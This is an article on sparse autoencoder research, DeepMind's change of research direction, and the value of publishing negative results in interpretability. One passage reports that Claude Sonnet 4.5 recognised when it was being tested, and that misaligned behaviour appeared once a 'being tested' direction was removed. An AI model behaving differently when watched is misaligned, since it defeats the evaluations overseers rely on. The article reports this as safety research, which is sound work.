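| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

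"Near" is a generous term here, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training could therefore turn a random unit vector $r$ into

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves a lot of room to learn.

A stricter version kept the directions completely fixed, although the encoder could still learn when to activate them. In one SAE design, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. In another, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But probes that used one latent did as well as before in at least one comparison, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

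Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts, which undermines part of the early case for the technique. Low scores on sparse probing are also hard to interpret, because the test barely distinguishes trained directions from random ones. They can still show that an SAE is not useful for a task, which is what the DeepMind team was testing for. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

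### The team's change of direction

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped treating the near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, find measurable tasks that stand in for them, and try the simplest methods first. This change brought the team closer to Marks's view that the failures should lower expectations for more than SAEs.

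Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity. In hindsight, the team says it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and that it would have learned more from practical tasks.

One of its main examples comes from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had found this direction by comparing activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team writes that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

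A commenter on the announcement objected that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their work. This seriously challenges the idea that a large advance should already have proved useful. The team accepts that the objection might be right and wants some researchers to continue with basic science, but it thinks too many people already do this work relative to its value. The objection is also weaker for SAEs than for most basic science, because much of their appeal was the practical help they were expected to give AI safety.

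The team has not abandoned SAEs. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its earlier SAE collection, in December 2025. Smith, Nanda and three colleagues also published an SAE toolkit for analysing data in 2025, which is cited in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). Researchers elsewhere are still looking for applications, as in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), and for alternatives. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which appeared in October, uses sparse coding, an older, related technique, to discover concepts more consistently.

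## The case for publishing negative results

Smith and colleagues published their reasons for stopping work on SAEs, though they could have kept them private. In doing so, they followed advice that Nanda gives to other researchers. In a 2025 guide to doing research, he counts publishing negative results as part of truth-seeking, which means trying to find out what is true even when something else would make a better story. In another guide that year, he tells newcomers that "well-analyzed" negative or inconclusive results are much better than a poorly supported positive result.

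The norm of publishing negative results is broad if it includes inconclusive ones. When a test was too weak, analyzing its results cannot settle the question, but the next team can use the analysis to work out how large a test they would need.

Nanda recommends publishing negative results but does not argue for it at length. The case for it rests on four claims: selective publication misleads readers, interpretability researchers leave many failures unpublished, careful analysis makes a failure worth reading about, and publishing it does authors no serious harm.

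### What readers see when failures stay private

Suppose researchers test a new technique on 40 tasks, and it really helps on 10% of them. Their tests detect a real benefit 80% of the time. On the other tasks, weak baselines make the technique look helpful 20% of the time. The expected results are:

| | Technique helps | Technique does not help | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 4 | 36 | 40 |
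| Apparent successes | 3.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Apparent failures | 0.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

If the researchers publish every success and a tenth of the failures, readers see 10.4 successes and about 3 failures. The technique seems to work in 78% of the published tests, compared with 26% of all the tests the researchers ran.

Publishing every failure would lower the readers' figure to 26%, still well above the true 10%. All 7.2 expected false successes would remain in the literature, outnumbering the real ones by more than two to one, and only better baselines could remove them. If better baselines cut the rate of false benefits from 20% to 5%, the expected number of false successes would fall to 1.8, and almost two-thirds of the successes would be real.

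Readers who knew that only a tenth of failures appear in print could multiply the published failures by ten and recover the right rate. In practice nobody knows the fraction. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to correct for selective publication using published results alone. They studied attempts to diagnose brain disorders with machine learning, where larger studies tend to report lower accuracy. This is odd, because more data should not make a properly trained model worse. They model the accuracy found in a study of $n$ people as

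$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n,$$

and assume that researchers publish only if $y_n$ exceeds some threshold. $A$ is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. The second term is the shortfall from having limited data ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both negative). The last term, $w_n$, covers luck and overfitting, and its spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Small studies therefore get very high or very low scores more often, and the threshold hides the low ones.

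The model's estimated limit for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans was 88%, and a later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%. Its estimate for autism was less accurate, at 87%, while a later study with a sample of 1,026 reported 75%. Statistical correction is therefore a poor substitute for access to the negative results.

Psychology allows a more direct comparison because some of its journals offer Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may prefer this format for riskier hypotheses, so selective publication might not explain the whole gap.

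### The drawer in interpretability

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two published negative results on SAEs in downstream tasks: the unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, and Chaudhary and Geiger's finding that SAE latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. That is very few for such a popular technique, but it doesn't prove that researchers were hiding failures. Most SAE studies had relied on proxies such as reconstruction error, so many groups may never have run a downstream test.

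At least one set of results got less attention than it deserved. A commenter on the DeepMind post described experiments from 2023 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The commenter's group found that linear probes were very good at classification but their directions did not work for steering, while the difference-in-means method worked well for both. These results appeared only in a forum post and as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that a separate paper might have helped. AxBench reported much the same pattern in 2025. The 2023 experiments did not include SAEs, but they could have given SAE researchers a strong baseline more than a year earlier.

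Nobody seems to have counted the unpublished failures in interpretability. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that negative and partial results are scattered across forum posts, Twitter threads, chat servers and private messages, but they don't estimate how many there are. If they are right, well-connected researchers hear about many failures that newcomers have to repeat.

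There are figures for other fields. Franco and colleagues (2014), whom Lee also cites, found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, so a lot of the loss happens before peer review. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. They concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse than standard methods. Unpublished negative results may be more or less common in interpretability.

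The well-known failures of SAEs are also a poor guide to what other negative results remain unpublished. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, point out that failures of established methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. SAEs were already famous, so people were interested in their failures. If someone invents an alternative to SAEs and it never works, few people will have a reason to read about it.

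### How an optimistic result turned negative

Kantamneni and Engels began their work on SAE probes with a two-week research sprint in Nanda's MATS group. They expected that limiting a probe to meaningful latents would give it an advantage when training data were scarce or unreliable. They collected more than 60 binary classification datasets and compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods.

The SAE probes beat the best ordinary method 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels to make them incorrect, SAE probes beat logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, on more than 40% of the datasets. With more flipped labels, the figure rose above 60%. In their post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", the researchers concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition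 to a practitioner's toolkit.

But a method that wins 35% of the time is only useful to people who can tell in advance when it will win. For the full paper, Kantamneni and colleagues expanded the collection to 113 datasets and designed a test of this, which they called the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner has a set of ordinary methods, $B$, and picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are examples set aside for making this choice. The researchers then add the SAE probes, $S$, to the set and let the practitioner choose again. If $m^*(M)$ is the method chosen from a set $M$, the benefit of having SAEs is

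$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big).$$

Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and the best ordinary method scores 0.90, so a practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.87 on the test data and the ordinary method scores 0.89, the practitioner's test score is 0.02 lower than it would have been had the SAE probe not been available.

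With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, the practitioner would have picked SAE probes more often, on up to 40 datasets, but the average score still did not improve meaningfully. To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were wrong too. They found no meaningful average improvement at any level of label error.

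The most promising result of the first post had mostly disappeared. It partly held up on one dataset, about grammar, where a single latent judged apparently mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did. In the first post, Kantamneni and Engels had also picked their SAE by its scores on the test data, a practice that the later paper warns can create a false advantage. But they had given the ordinary methods similar help, so this may not explain much of the change.

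SAEs then seemed to do better with a different method. When the probes used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the researchers took each latent's highest value across the whole text. An earlier Anthropic study had used the same approach and reported a small advantage for SAEs.

However, the SAE probe could now use the whole text while its competitor still read one token. The Anthropic researchers had tried to make this fair by taking the highest value of each dimension of the raw activations, but a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and this works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better competitor:

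$$\mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\cdot (x_t \cdot v), \quad \text{summed over the tokens } t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The probe learns one direction, $q$, that determines how much weight each token gets, and another, $v$, that determines what to read from it. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against this baseline, with a choice between last-token and whole-text versions for both the SAE and the baseline.

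These percentages depend on very few datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper says the comparison used 60. The better baseline removed most of the gain but not all of it, since 8.7% is still higher than the original 2.2%.

The researchers also looked for causes. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. Other researchers can learn something specific from this about when such probes will fail, which they could not learn from a table of poor scores.

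Kantamneni and Engels retitled their first post and added a correction at the top saying their results were now "substantially more negative". Without the extra work, the optimistic version would have remained uncorrected and looked like a reasonable success for SAEs.

Further work could also shift the result back in favor of SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets when the probes used every latent, combined many tokens and recorded only whether each latent was on or off. Their baselines read a single token, so the comparison had the same weakness as before. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried recording latents only as on or off and found no significant benefit, but they accept that further tuning might help SAEs. They advise putting equal effort into SAE probes and baselines.

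### What it costs the authors

Nanda says he has had "nothing but positive feedback" for publishing negative results, and he credits a healthy culture in mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind post was also well received on the forum LessWrong, where moderators "curated" it, meaning they recommended it to readers. In the curation notice, they praised the team for reporting negative results, explaining how those results had changed the team's direction, and seeming well calibrated about how far to change.

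This is encouraging, but Nanda leads a team at a large company and many readers already trust his judgement. A junior researcher who needs papers to get a job takes a bigger risk. Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning reviewers judge papers by their methods' performance because it is an easy measure. They have a personal interest in the question, since they admit that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results. Lan and colleagues say that checking and correcting interpretability research brings little prestige. Engels was on a graduate fellowship when he co-led the SAE probing paper, which shows that junior researchers can publish a negative result, but he and Kantamneni had Nanda as their senior author.

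Writing up negative results also takes time, and some of Nanda's other advice adds to the work. He tells people starting out to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to drop a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. This is probably a good way to find promising projects, but it leaves many abandoned ones, and writing each of them up carefully could take longer than the sprint did.

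Informal posts take less work. The DeepMind team's post also included a new training penalty for SAEs, intended to remove latents that are active too often. A commenter worried that the penalty might move SAEs further from the model's own features. A team member replied that this was "pretty plausible" and that the team would have checked more if it had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it was better to release the idea than not. That seems reasonable for a suggestion, but it leaves readers to do the checking.

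Publishing can also put employers at a disadvantage when they face competition. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues (2021), in which sharing negative results is best for both society and the competing researchers as long as competition is not too fierce. In a winner-takes-all race, a researcher who reveals a dead end saves rivals from exploring it.

AI companies are in a similar race. In April 2025, soon after the SAE post, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons in which Gemini models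 looked worse than competitors' models. One researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer".

Google DeepMind published its negative SAE results despite these limits. But those results were about a research technique, and the team had tested it on Gemma, a model that anyone can download. The company might never have published a similar failure involving Gemini. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a company publishes all its embarrassing results because it has published one.

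Karl and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the burden on authors. Conferences could review the idea and experimental design before seeing any results, and winners of machine learning competitions could describe what they tried before finding their solution. Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers get credit for negative results and partial experiments, but nobody has yet shown that it would attract enough users. There is better evidence for reviewing papers without their results, given the high share of negative findings in Registered Reports. However, Karl and colleagues note that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning, and they suspect the field moves too fast for it. Lee thinks the pressure to publish positive results will remain unless hiring and promotion committees also start to value reports of failure.

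### When the negative result is wrong

A negative result can mislead people if the researchers tuned the method badly, chose an unsuitable problem or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have similar problems, such as hand-picked datasets, and that good peer review should catch the problems in both.

This answer is only partly convincing. A programming error is more likely to break a method than to improve it, so carelessness produces failures more easily than successes. Peer review also misses a lot. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed interpretability studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results impossible to compare.

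The share of negative results that are wrong depends on the technique and the test. In the example of 40 tasks, only 0.8 of the 29.6 negative results were wrong, or about 3%, because the technique rarely worked and the tests usually detected it when it did. Suppose instead that the technique helps on 20 of the 40 tasks, but carelessly run tests detect the benefit only 40% of the time. They miss 12 real benefits and correctly report 16 failures, so 43% of the negative results are wrong, and publishing them could lead researchers to abandon a useful technique.

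Authors can guard against this by showing that their version of the method works where it is known to work, and by trying hard to make it work where it fails, as the DeepMind team did when it retrained its SAEs. Karl and colleagues want reviewers to look for an explanation of the failure, or at least an intuition and some questions that could lead to one.

Lee warns that many careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports, and proposes sorting failures into three groups: flawed experiments, sound experiments with a negative outcome, and cases where it is impossible to tell which. Sound experiments are almost always informative, but a flawed one is worth reporting only if others are likely to make the same mistake.

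Karl and colleagues would also leave out most failures that were obvious in advance. This would save readers time but bring back some of the original distortion, because readers can't estimate how often a technique succeeds from its surprising failures alone. A short entry in a public log, giving the method, task, baseline and score, would be enough for that estimate, and authors could reserve full analysis for failures that readers can learn something new from. Few people would want to read such a log, but Lee argues that language models have made records of this kind much easier to search. Lee has not tested whether this helps researchers avoid dead ends.
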